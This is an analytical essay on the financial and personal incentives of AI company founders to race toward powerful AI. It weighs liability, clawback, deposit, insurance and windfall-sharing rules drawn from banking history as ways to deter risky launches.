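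Anthropic's employees hold far more options, but these now behave much like shares too. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average strike price of $2.91. At the offer price of $83, each was worth about $80 if exercised immediately. If the share price halved, this value would fall by 52%, barely more than the loss on a share. The options are no longer strongly convex, as they were when the shares were worth a few dollars.

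Musk's award still has the convex shape. *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX* (Gerut, 2026) describes its targets, which include a $7.5 trillion company, a human colony on Mars and data centres in space. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that meeting them all could earn him $650 billion to $700 billion. But SpaceX calls the Mars and data-centre goals "improbable", and a pay consultant put his chance of meeting them at zero. An award so unlikely to pay out gives him little reason to gamble. His other 4.3 billion shares, worth about $580 billion at the planned listing price of $135, probably matter much more to him.

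Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also earns money from search and advertising. If a breakthrough doubled the value of the AI business, any Alphabet shares DeepMind's leaders hold would rise by a smaller proportion, which makes a large personal windfall less likely.

### Whether the money is enough

Suppose a founder with $20 billion spends 4% of it a year, or $800 million, and success would double the fortune. On the log utility curve, that would justify a risk of death of up to about 4%. With *γ* at 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 280,000. Both limits are far below 25%, so if Amodei thought his own decision created a 25% chance of his death, more money could not justify it on either curve. The prospect of wealth would have been a much stronger motive before he was rich.

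Altman's case is even harder to explain by money. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) describes an October 2026 *Vanity Fair* interview in which he confirmed that he has no direct stake in OpenAI. His only exposure is a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment. He called this arrangement a mistake because people trust him less for it. He also said that money used to motivate him strongly but that there is no more "stuff" he wants, which is roughly what bounded utility would predict.

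When asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted to do the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. These are private rewards too, so the interview supports premise 2 but undermines the version based on shares. A person's account of their own motives is weak evidence, but Altman had little to gain by admitting to an interest in power.

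### Giving the money away

Each Anthropic co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though Gerut notes that the pledges aren't legally binding. A founder with $20 billion who kept the promise would have $4 billion left. If the share price then doubled, the founder's own wealth would still double, to $8 billion. The pledge therefore weakens the private incentive only a little, though it is some evidence against premise 3.

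Planning to give money away can make a person more willing to take financial risks. A second $16 billion would add almost nothing to a founder's own life, but a charity could probably use much of it nearly as well as the first. A donor therefore has less reason than a spender to choose a safe fortune over a gamble on a larger one. This reasoning doesn't apply to gambles that risk extinction, because extinction would kill the people the charity was meant to help.

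### Power without money

Anthropic's co-founders can give away most of their wealth and keep their voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on the profits. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how to use those votes.

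Amodei and his co-founders control this share together. Each has one vote on how to use it, and if they don't reach a majority, it follows the public shareholders' votes. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Musk's SpaceX award also gives him voting power before it pays him. The 1.3 billion shares carry ten votes each, which he can use even if he never meets the targets. Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes, according to the trading platform Webull.

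Stuart Russell's theory that investors would replace a chief executive who stopped alone therefore doesn't fit these companies well. Public shareholders could not remove Amodei, Musk or Zuckerberg against the wishes of those who hold most of the votes. The companies would still face commercial pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. It needs enormous revenue to pay for this, and a long pause would make that revenue harder to earn.

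### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On September 12, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He also promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, on the same terms as employees, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). Altman and Musk backed the call for a slowdown, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

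The proposals became more detailed in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

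David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can benefit from costly rules. If mandatory testing cost every developer $500 million a year, Anthropic could easily pay, but a start-up with $300 million would have to close. Quartz similarly read Amodei's January essay as partly an attempt to position Anthropic.

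But some of the proposals would be an odd way to hold back rivals. The 60-to-90-day wait would apply first to the company with the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position would do better to ask for expensive paperwork. A company that is behind, though, may support the wait out of self-interest.

These calls also don't show that the leaders are unselfish, since a selfish developer who fears death can want a law that binds everyone and keep building until it passes. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing in roughly this way. The company will let the evaluators in on its own, but it wants the rest of the slowdown to apply to the whole industry. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to automate AI research.

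Actions that put a company at a disadvantage when its rivals do nothing are better evidence. Altman told *Fortune* that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to list its shares in 2026, given everything happening with safety. Waiting may not be much of a sacrifice, since the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already inclined to wait, partly because of how SpaceX's shares had performed, and Altman has almost no shares to sell. Anthropic's promise to the evaluators is a better example, since outsiders with an employee's access could discover embarrassing problems, though it is probably a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model would be.

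### Other explanations for the same conduct

Several explanations fit a leader who warns about AI and keeps building it, but they imply different behaviour in situations that could actually arise.

| Why the leader keeps building | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| The private prize is worth the risk | The leader slows down only if rivals do, and resists personal penalties |
| The leader thinks the risk is small | The leader accepts large penalties for a catastrophe, expecting never to pay them |
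| The leader thinks their company makes AI safer | The company uses a lead to slow down, and gives way to a more careful rival |
| The leader wants to help other people | The leader gives up money or power to make AI safer or share its benefits |
| The leader would accept AI replacing humanity | The leader opposes keeping AI under human control, even when doing so costs little |

Zuckerberg's statements fit a belief that the risk is small. Willingness to accept a penalty after a disaster would be a useful test of that belief, because promising to pay would be expensive for someone who thought the risk was large. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million should expect a $10 billion penalty to cost them only $10,000 on average. The test works only for disasters with survivors who could collect the penalty.

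It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's leaders believe they make AI safer. A company has good reason to race its rivals if it thinks they are more dangerous, but also if it only wants the prize. These two kinds of company would behave differently once they had a comfortable lead. The first could give up some of its lead to work on safety, while the second would have no reason to unless it feared for its own survival.

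The length of the pause a leader wants might help show whether they are more concerned about people alive today or future generations. In the earlier example, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would launch about 30 years later than someone who counted only living people. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is much closer to the short pauses Bostrom favours for people alive today. But Amodei may have proposed only what he thought Congress might pass, and the wait could apply many times as models improve.

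In a June 2026 post described in Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), Altman argued for spreading AI widely rather than leaving it in the hands of a few companies or governments. This position is consistent with wanting to help people, but it also suits a company that sells AI to more than a billion of them. His argument would be much more persuasive if OpenAI gave up some of its own control.

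A few prominent people seem willing to see AI replace humanity. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the methods that train AI by trial and error, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone. Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because they think it will be morally better than people. Critch's estimates concern the industry's workers rather than its chief executives.

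Hendrycks's evidence about Anthropic's leaders mostly concerns their friends, spouses and former housemates in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names endorses human extinction. A vote for a law keeping humans in charge of every part of society would test whether they would risk extinction. A selfish leader might obey the law if it also bound rivals, but a leader who believed that AIs would make a better world could have a reason to break it.

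## Rules that make executives answer personally for losses

Laws can make a dangerous launch less attractive to a selfish executive by changing what the executive stands to gain or lose. Suppose an executive can earn $19 million from a safe product or a $20 million bonus from a risky one that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster two years later. If the bonus arrives at launch and nobody can take it back, the risky product pays the executive more.

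| Rule for the risky product | Executive's result without a disaster | Result after a disaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bonus at launch | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Deferred or recoverable bonus | $20 million | Nothing | $18 million |
| Personal liability of $50 million | $20 million | −$30 million | $15 million |
| Half of any pay above $10 million goes to others | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |

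If things go wrong, the company can cancel a bonus it has held back for some years (*deferred pay*) or demand back one it has already paid (a *clawback*). Either would lead this executive to choose the safe product, and so would personal liability, which can take more than the bonus.

Profit-sharing reduces the executive's gain but not their loss. Under the same rule, the safe product would pay $14.5 million, so the executive would still choose the risky one, though its advantage would be half as large. Profit-sharing therefore matters most to someone who already has a lot to lose from failure, such as their life.

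Banking provides most of the evidence, because governments have tried for two centuries to stop bankers from gambling with depositors' money.

### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

From 1817 until 1933, shareholders in most American banks had *double liability*. If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also owe its creditors up to the shares' face value. Suppose someone owns shares with a face value and market value of $100, and the bank could take a gamble that is equally likely to make them worth $240 or nothing. With ordinary limited liability, the gamble is worth $120 on average, so the shareholder wants the bank to take it. With double liability, failure costs the shareholder another $100, which lowers the average to $70, so the shareholder wants the bank to avoid the gamble.

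Some states required only ordinary limited liability for the banks they regulated. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, 2021) uses this difference to compare nearby banks of similar size during the Great Depression. The paper counts a bank as distressed if it closed, even temporarily, if another bank took it over, or if it had to sell new shares to replace lost capital. Banks with ordinary limited liability were 29% more likely to become distressed, 69% more likely to be taken over, and 20% more likely to close permanently.

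Shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so the money couldn't have kept the bank open. That makes this a better test of incentives than a rule requiring banks to hold more capital, which also helps them absorb losses. But banks with and without the extra liability had similar debts and cash holdings just before the Depression. The banks with ordinary liability may have made riskier loans or gambled after their first losses. Or their depositors, who had less protection, may simply have panicked sooner.

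That protection can undermine the rule's purpose, because depositors who expect shareholders to repay them have less reason to watch the bank. In New York and New Jersey, there is no sign that double liability reduced banks' risk before the Depression, although it made deposits less prone to runs. Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) found that double liability did reduce risk-taking but didn't guarantee stability when distress was widespread.

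Aldunate suspects that double liability worked mainly because bank managers owned a lot of shares. Many AI founders do too, but most of their wealth may be in those shares. If a disaster destroyed the company, a founder with a $20 billion stake would lose it and couldn't pay another $20 billion. A double liability rule for founders would therefore have to require them to keep other assets that could be used to pay.

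### Bankers who married at different times

The most direct evidence on personal liability comes from New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the older law, creditors could often take property that a banker's wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected such property, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. A banker with $10,000 whose wife brought another $10,000 to the marriage might therefore have $20,000 at risk if they married before the law passed, but only $10,000 if they married afterward.

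*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks whose managers married before these laws with banks whose managers married after them. The second group borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Bankers who married later were probably younger on average, and younger people might take more risk anyway. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which is harder to explain by age. This is good evidence that people take more care with other people's money when their own household might have to pay for a failure. However, the threat in New England was the loss of a family's property, which a banker would survive.

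### Taking back pay

By 2013, about 60% of the companies in the S&P 1500 had clawback provisions, up from about 1% in 2000. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that these provisions made companies' shares less volatile, apparently because executives invested and borrowed more cautiously. Companies choose whether to adopt clawbacks, so a company might adopt one because it had already decided to become more careful. Babenko and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar companies and using statistical methods designed to separate the effect of clawbacks from the choice to adopt them, and each approach gave the same answer.

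Shareholders benefited on average, but less at companies that spent heavily on research or had many opportunities to grow. All the leading AI developers fit that description, so their shareholders might resist a clawback that would make the public safer.

Companies also rarely use the clawback provisions they have. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Clawback provisions* (2016), 272 companies with these provisions had to correct their published earnings between 2001 and 2013, but fewer than ten clawbacks followed. Large recoveries do happen. John Stumpf, who led Wells Fargo, forfeited more than $40 million when he retired during the bank's fake accounts scandal.

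Risk may have fallen despite rare enforcement because executives overestimate the chance of losing their pay, or because boards that adopt clawbacks also supervise executives better in other ways. Many clawbacks apply only when a company has misstated its accounts, so an AI executive who launched a dangerous model but reported the revenue correctly would keep the bonus.

### Britain's senior managers

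Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how hard it was to hold any particular banker responsible. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. Under the *duty of responsibility*, regulators can act against a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that person's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators must also approve senior managers as suitable before they take the job.

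Regulators have taken little enforcement action. The law firm Ashurst found that neither regulator had taken any action under the duty of responsibility in more than eight years. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had 21 open investigations into senior managers at the end of October 2024. According to HSF Kramer (2024), another law firm, the FCA had acted in two senior manager cases since 2022 and closed 28 without action.

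Regulators have had a little more success under separate conduct rules. Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB, was the first person they penalised for breaking the rules written specifically for senior managers. Linklaters says the case rested on his statement of responsibilities, which put him in charge of moving the bank to a new computer system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety, later fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808. According to JD Supra, this was only the third successful case against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules.

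The small number of cases could mean that the threat of enforcement deters misconduct. But a fine of £118,808 with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement costs a manager about £12,000 on average, which is small next to many senior bankers' bonuses. The written statements may have done more good than the fines, because a manager who has signed one can't easily claim that a problem was somebody else's responsibility.

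Britain has since relaxed several of these rules. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four and lets firms start paying out the deferred part in the first year instead of the third. The amount firms must defer from a £1 million bonus fell from £600,000 (60%) to £468,000 (40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest).

The PRA found that about 70% of the bad results of risky decisions came to light within four years, and less than half within three. So roughly three in ten would emerge after a manager had received the whole bonus, although regulators could still require firms to claw it back. An AI disaster might appear much sooner than a bad loan, or much later if the developer gradually lost control of a system already in wide use.

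In April 2026, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* set out plans to halve the regime's administrative burden. Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying regulators, without getting their approval in advance. The plans would also remove from the statute a requirement that firms certify less senior staff every year. Senior managers would remain personally accountable. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the necessary bill entered the House of Lords in May and had reached committee stage by the end of June. Regulators made smaller changes under their existing powers in April, such as letting someone do a senior job while their application is pending.

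### What personal penalties cost

Personal penalties can make people too cautious. Suppose a new product has a 99% chance of bringing society $10 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm. It is worth launching because the average net benefit is $8.9 billion. But an executive who would earn $10 million from success and lose a $2 billion fortune after failure would refuse, because launching would cost them about $10 million on average. To avoid this, a rule can spare executives who took reasonable steps, as Britain's does.

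If a company buys its directors insurance that pays any damages they owe, a $50 million judgment may do little more than embarrass them. Lawmakers can prevent this by banning such cover, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission already bars listed companies from compensating executives for pay recovered under its clawback rule. Companies can also weaken the penalty by raising salaries to make up for the risk, or by shifting pay from bonuses to salary, which is harder to recover. The PRA hopes that easier deferral rules will encourage firms to move pay back into bonuses.

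Strict rules can also make recruitment harder. The PRA and the FCA relaxed the bonus rules to simplify them and help the British economy compete, but they also expected the changes to help firms attract and keep staff. Banks have an interest in making that argument, but any country that acts alone does face this problem. An executive who sees a 2% yearly chance of losing $50 million would want at least $1 million more a year to take the job.

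More worryingly for AI, penalties might attract the wrong people. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million would demand only $50 extra for the same liability, so a company trying to save on executive pay might hire an overconfident chief executive. Someone with no fortune to lose would also accept the liability easily. Regulators therefore have another reason to judge whether a person is suitable before they start.

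### Who is liable under AI law

Current AI laws mostly penalise companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

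A founder who owns 1.4% of a company bears $14,000 of a $1 million penalty through their shares. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $3 billion, and the same founder's share would be $42 million. For a founder worth $20 billion, that is about 0.2% of their wealth.

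None of these laws makes a named executive answer for the company's violations the way Britain's banking rules do. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice make particular managers responsible for severe risks, but the company still pays any fine. Ordinary law can hold executives liable for fraud they personally commit or harm they cause through negligence, but it usually requires proof of what the individual did, which is difficult when hundreds of people worked on a model.

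*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before members of the US Congress. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and put government evaluators inside AI companies. As described, the liable developer would normally be the company, not its chief executive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but like the other two it would let the government block dangerous models.

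### Punishing the launch instead of the disaster

No court can fine or imprison anyone after human extinction, so any penalty for risking extinction has to come earlier. One option is to punish unsafe conduct even if it does no harm, as the law punishes drunk drivers who haven't hurt anyone.

In the toy example, a developer whose life is worth 1 now and would be worth 1.1 after success accepts a 5% risk of death. Suppose a law punishes anyone who launches a system without passing certain safety tests. If the developer expects to be punished after a successful launch, a penalty that reduces the value of their life by about 0.047, just under 5% of its present value, is enough to make them refuse. If there is only an even chance of getting caught, the reduction has to be about 0.095.

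A fine may not be enough to impose such a loss on a very rich person. With *γ* at 2, someone who spends $40 million a year would lose only about 0.1% of their utility if a fine took nine-tenths of that spending. To reduce their utility by 4.7%, a fine would have to leave them with about $120,000 a year. With log utility, losing nine-tenths of their spending would reduce it by 18%, which is more than enough. So fines won't do much to deter a founder who is too rich to be tempted by more money. Prison, a ban from the industry or the loss of voting control might deter them.

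SB 53 already punishes conduct to some extent, since a company can be penalised for breaking its own safety plan even if nobody is hurt. But companies write those plans themselves, and a regulator can punish an unsafe launch only if it can recognise one. If the tests miss the dangerous behaviour, a developer can pass them honestly and still release a model that kills everyone.

### Money posted before launch

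Tan proposes that a developer set aside a large sum before launching a system, either in an account with an independent custodian or through a *catastrophe bond*, which holds the money in a separate legal entity. The developer would get the money back once the system had proved safe, but would lose it for launching without an independent safety certificate. Going bankrupt wouldn't let the company avoid this penalty, because it would no longer hold the money.

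In the race between two players described earlier, the catastrophe harms both and cancels out of each player's comparison. The deposit doesn't cancel, because only the player who launches first can lose it. The value the AI must have before a player would rather lead than follow becomes

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*ₚ] / [*π*(1 − 2*S*)]

Here *V*\* is that minimum value, *I* is the cost of launching, *π* is the probability that the AI is safe, and *S* is the share of its value that goes to the player who comes second. *D*ₚ is the sum the leader forfeits if the AI is unsafe, separate from the harm the catastrophe itself does.

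In the earlier example, launching costs $80 billion and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. With no deposit and no share for the loser, *V*\* is $100 billion. A $100 billion deposit has an expected cost of $20 billion and raises *V*\* to $125 billion (100 ÷ 0.8). If the loser also receives a quarter of the AI's value, *V*\* rises to $250 billion (100 ÷ 0.4). An AI worth $200 billion would then no longer be worth racing for.

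| Deposit | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets 10% | Loser gets 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $125 billion | $200 billion |
| $100 billion | $125 billion | $156 billion | $250 billion |
| $400 billion | $200 billion | $250 billion | $400 billion |

Tan calculates that in a winner-takes-all race, the leader would wait as long as a planner would only if the deposit were twice the harm each player suffers in a catastrophe. The planner counts both players' losses, while the leader's own loss cancels out. If a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, the deposit would have to be $2 trillion, and *V*\* would be $600 billion. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but says a smaller deposit still helps.

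The formula also counts the leader's deposit as lost only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If every unsafe AI killed everyone, a selfish developer wouldn't care about forfeiting money afterwards, and *V*\* would go back to $100 billion. The written proposal is stronger, because a developer who launches without a certificate forfeits the deposit even if nothing goes wrong. If a $100 billion loss were certain, it would be added in full to the cost of launching, and *V*\* would be $225 billion (180 ÷ 0.8).

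Tan also argues that developers can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so a threat aimed at survivable failures should make them more careful about all failures. This is plausible if the same flaw could cause either kind of failure, but the argument fails if a developer believes that a particular precaution matters only for preventing extinction. A government or company that expects total dominance from winning might also regard even a $100 billion deposit as part of the price of winning.

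### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another way to make developers pay for risking a disaster that nobody could sue over. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, Weil argues, courts should add *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensating the victims. The added amount would reflect the larger catastrophe the developer risked. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

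Suppose a way of deploying a model has a 1% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01% chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the larger disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, which at a 0.01% chance averages $1 billion. No company could pay $10 trillion. But if a court charged $100 billion after the small accident, the 1% chance of paying it would also cost the developer $1 billion on average. The developer would have the right incentive to avoid deploying the model that way, provided it could pay the $100 billion.

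The same method gives absurd results for extinction. A 0.01% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to $8 trillion of expected harm, so the damages after the small accident would have to be $800 trillion. A court could still award as much as the company could pay, which would be a strong deterrent even though it fell far short of that amount. American courts would probably refuse to do this, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages.

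Weil's damages also work only if near misses happen and come to light. A developer could respond to the threat of damages by preventing visible accidents without making extinction any less likely. The most dangerous system might cause no accidents until it could cause a fatal one, and damages would then come too late. They would work much better against a developer whose models fail often and in similar ways at every scale.

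### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a company less careful if it only moves the loss to someone else, a problem called *moral hazard*. But an insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover if the company won't improve. If a developer needs $20 billion of cover and has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that large, its annual premium would be at least $200 million. A precaution that halved the risk would cut the premium by about $100 million, even if the developer could never have paid $20 billion itself.

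Trout concludes that mandatory insurance could reduce harm from AI only if governments designed the requirement carefully. The best version would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, probably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, because they would all pay for a disaster at any one of them. Trout would forbid a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary, since no outsider would have a reason to check its work.

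Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance that protected companies in court without making anyone safer. An insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, but it could still stop a launch by refusing cover if it found a flaw that also made smaller disasters likely. Compulsory insurance would affect a founder mainly through this power, because a $200 million premium would be a small expense for the largest AI companies.

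### Sharing the prize

Under a *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Tan treats it as a treaty between rivals in which the winner shares with the loser. If the loser received half, neither player would gain by launching first. In the example where a catastrophe costs each player $1 trillion, a share of about 42% would be enough to make the players wait as long as the planner would.

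The effect of giving away part of the prize depends heavily on who receives it. With no deposit, giving a quarter to the rival doubles *V*\* from $100 billion to $200 billion. Giving the same quarter to charity raises it only to about $133 billion (80 ÷ 0.6), because the player who comes second still gets nothing. A company that gives profits to charity therefore leaves its rival with almost as much reason to race as before.

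A sharing agreement also has to hold when one side is about to win. Tan expects that letting rivals inspect each other's progress would ease the pressure to race while both were far from success. Near the end, though, a player who saw the other about to launch might rush out an unsafe system first. A guaranteed share would weaken that temptation if the player trusted the winner to pay. It is hard to see who would enforce the promise against a country or company that had just become far more powerful than everyone else.

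### Reaching someone who already risks death

Each rule's effect on the developer in the toy example depends heavily on whether they would survive a failure. The table shows the highest chance of failure they would accept. In the last column, half of all failures kill them and the other half leave them with a life worth 0.9.

| Rule | Every failure kills the developer | Half of failures kill the developer |
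|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9.1% | 15.4% |
| Punishment after a disaster cuts a survivor's life to 0.3 | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Others receive half of the developer's gain | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| A certain penalty of 0.05 for any unsafe launch | 4.8% | 8.0% |

Punishing survivors after a disaster has no effect in the first column, because nobody is left to punish. It has a large effect in the second, where the developer expected to survive half of the failures, but even a punishment as bad as death could lower the limit only to 9.1%. Sharing the gain and penalising the launch work in both columns because they change what happens when people survive, and a developer who would keep less of the gain has less reason to risk dying for it.

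All these figures assume that the developer can prevent the launch by refusing. If a rival would certainly launch instead, a developer who keeps half of the gain still does better by going first, unless the rules bind the rival too. The rules would also have to take away whatever the developer wants. A windfall clause that gave away all of a company's profits would still leave its founders in charge of the most powerful technology in the world, and founders who want power or a longer life might accept almost the same risk as before.

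A government with the power to block a launch can use it without knowing what the founder wants or how they feel about dying, but it has to judge the danger correctly and act before the system is beyond anyone's control.
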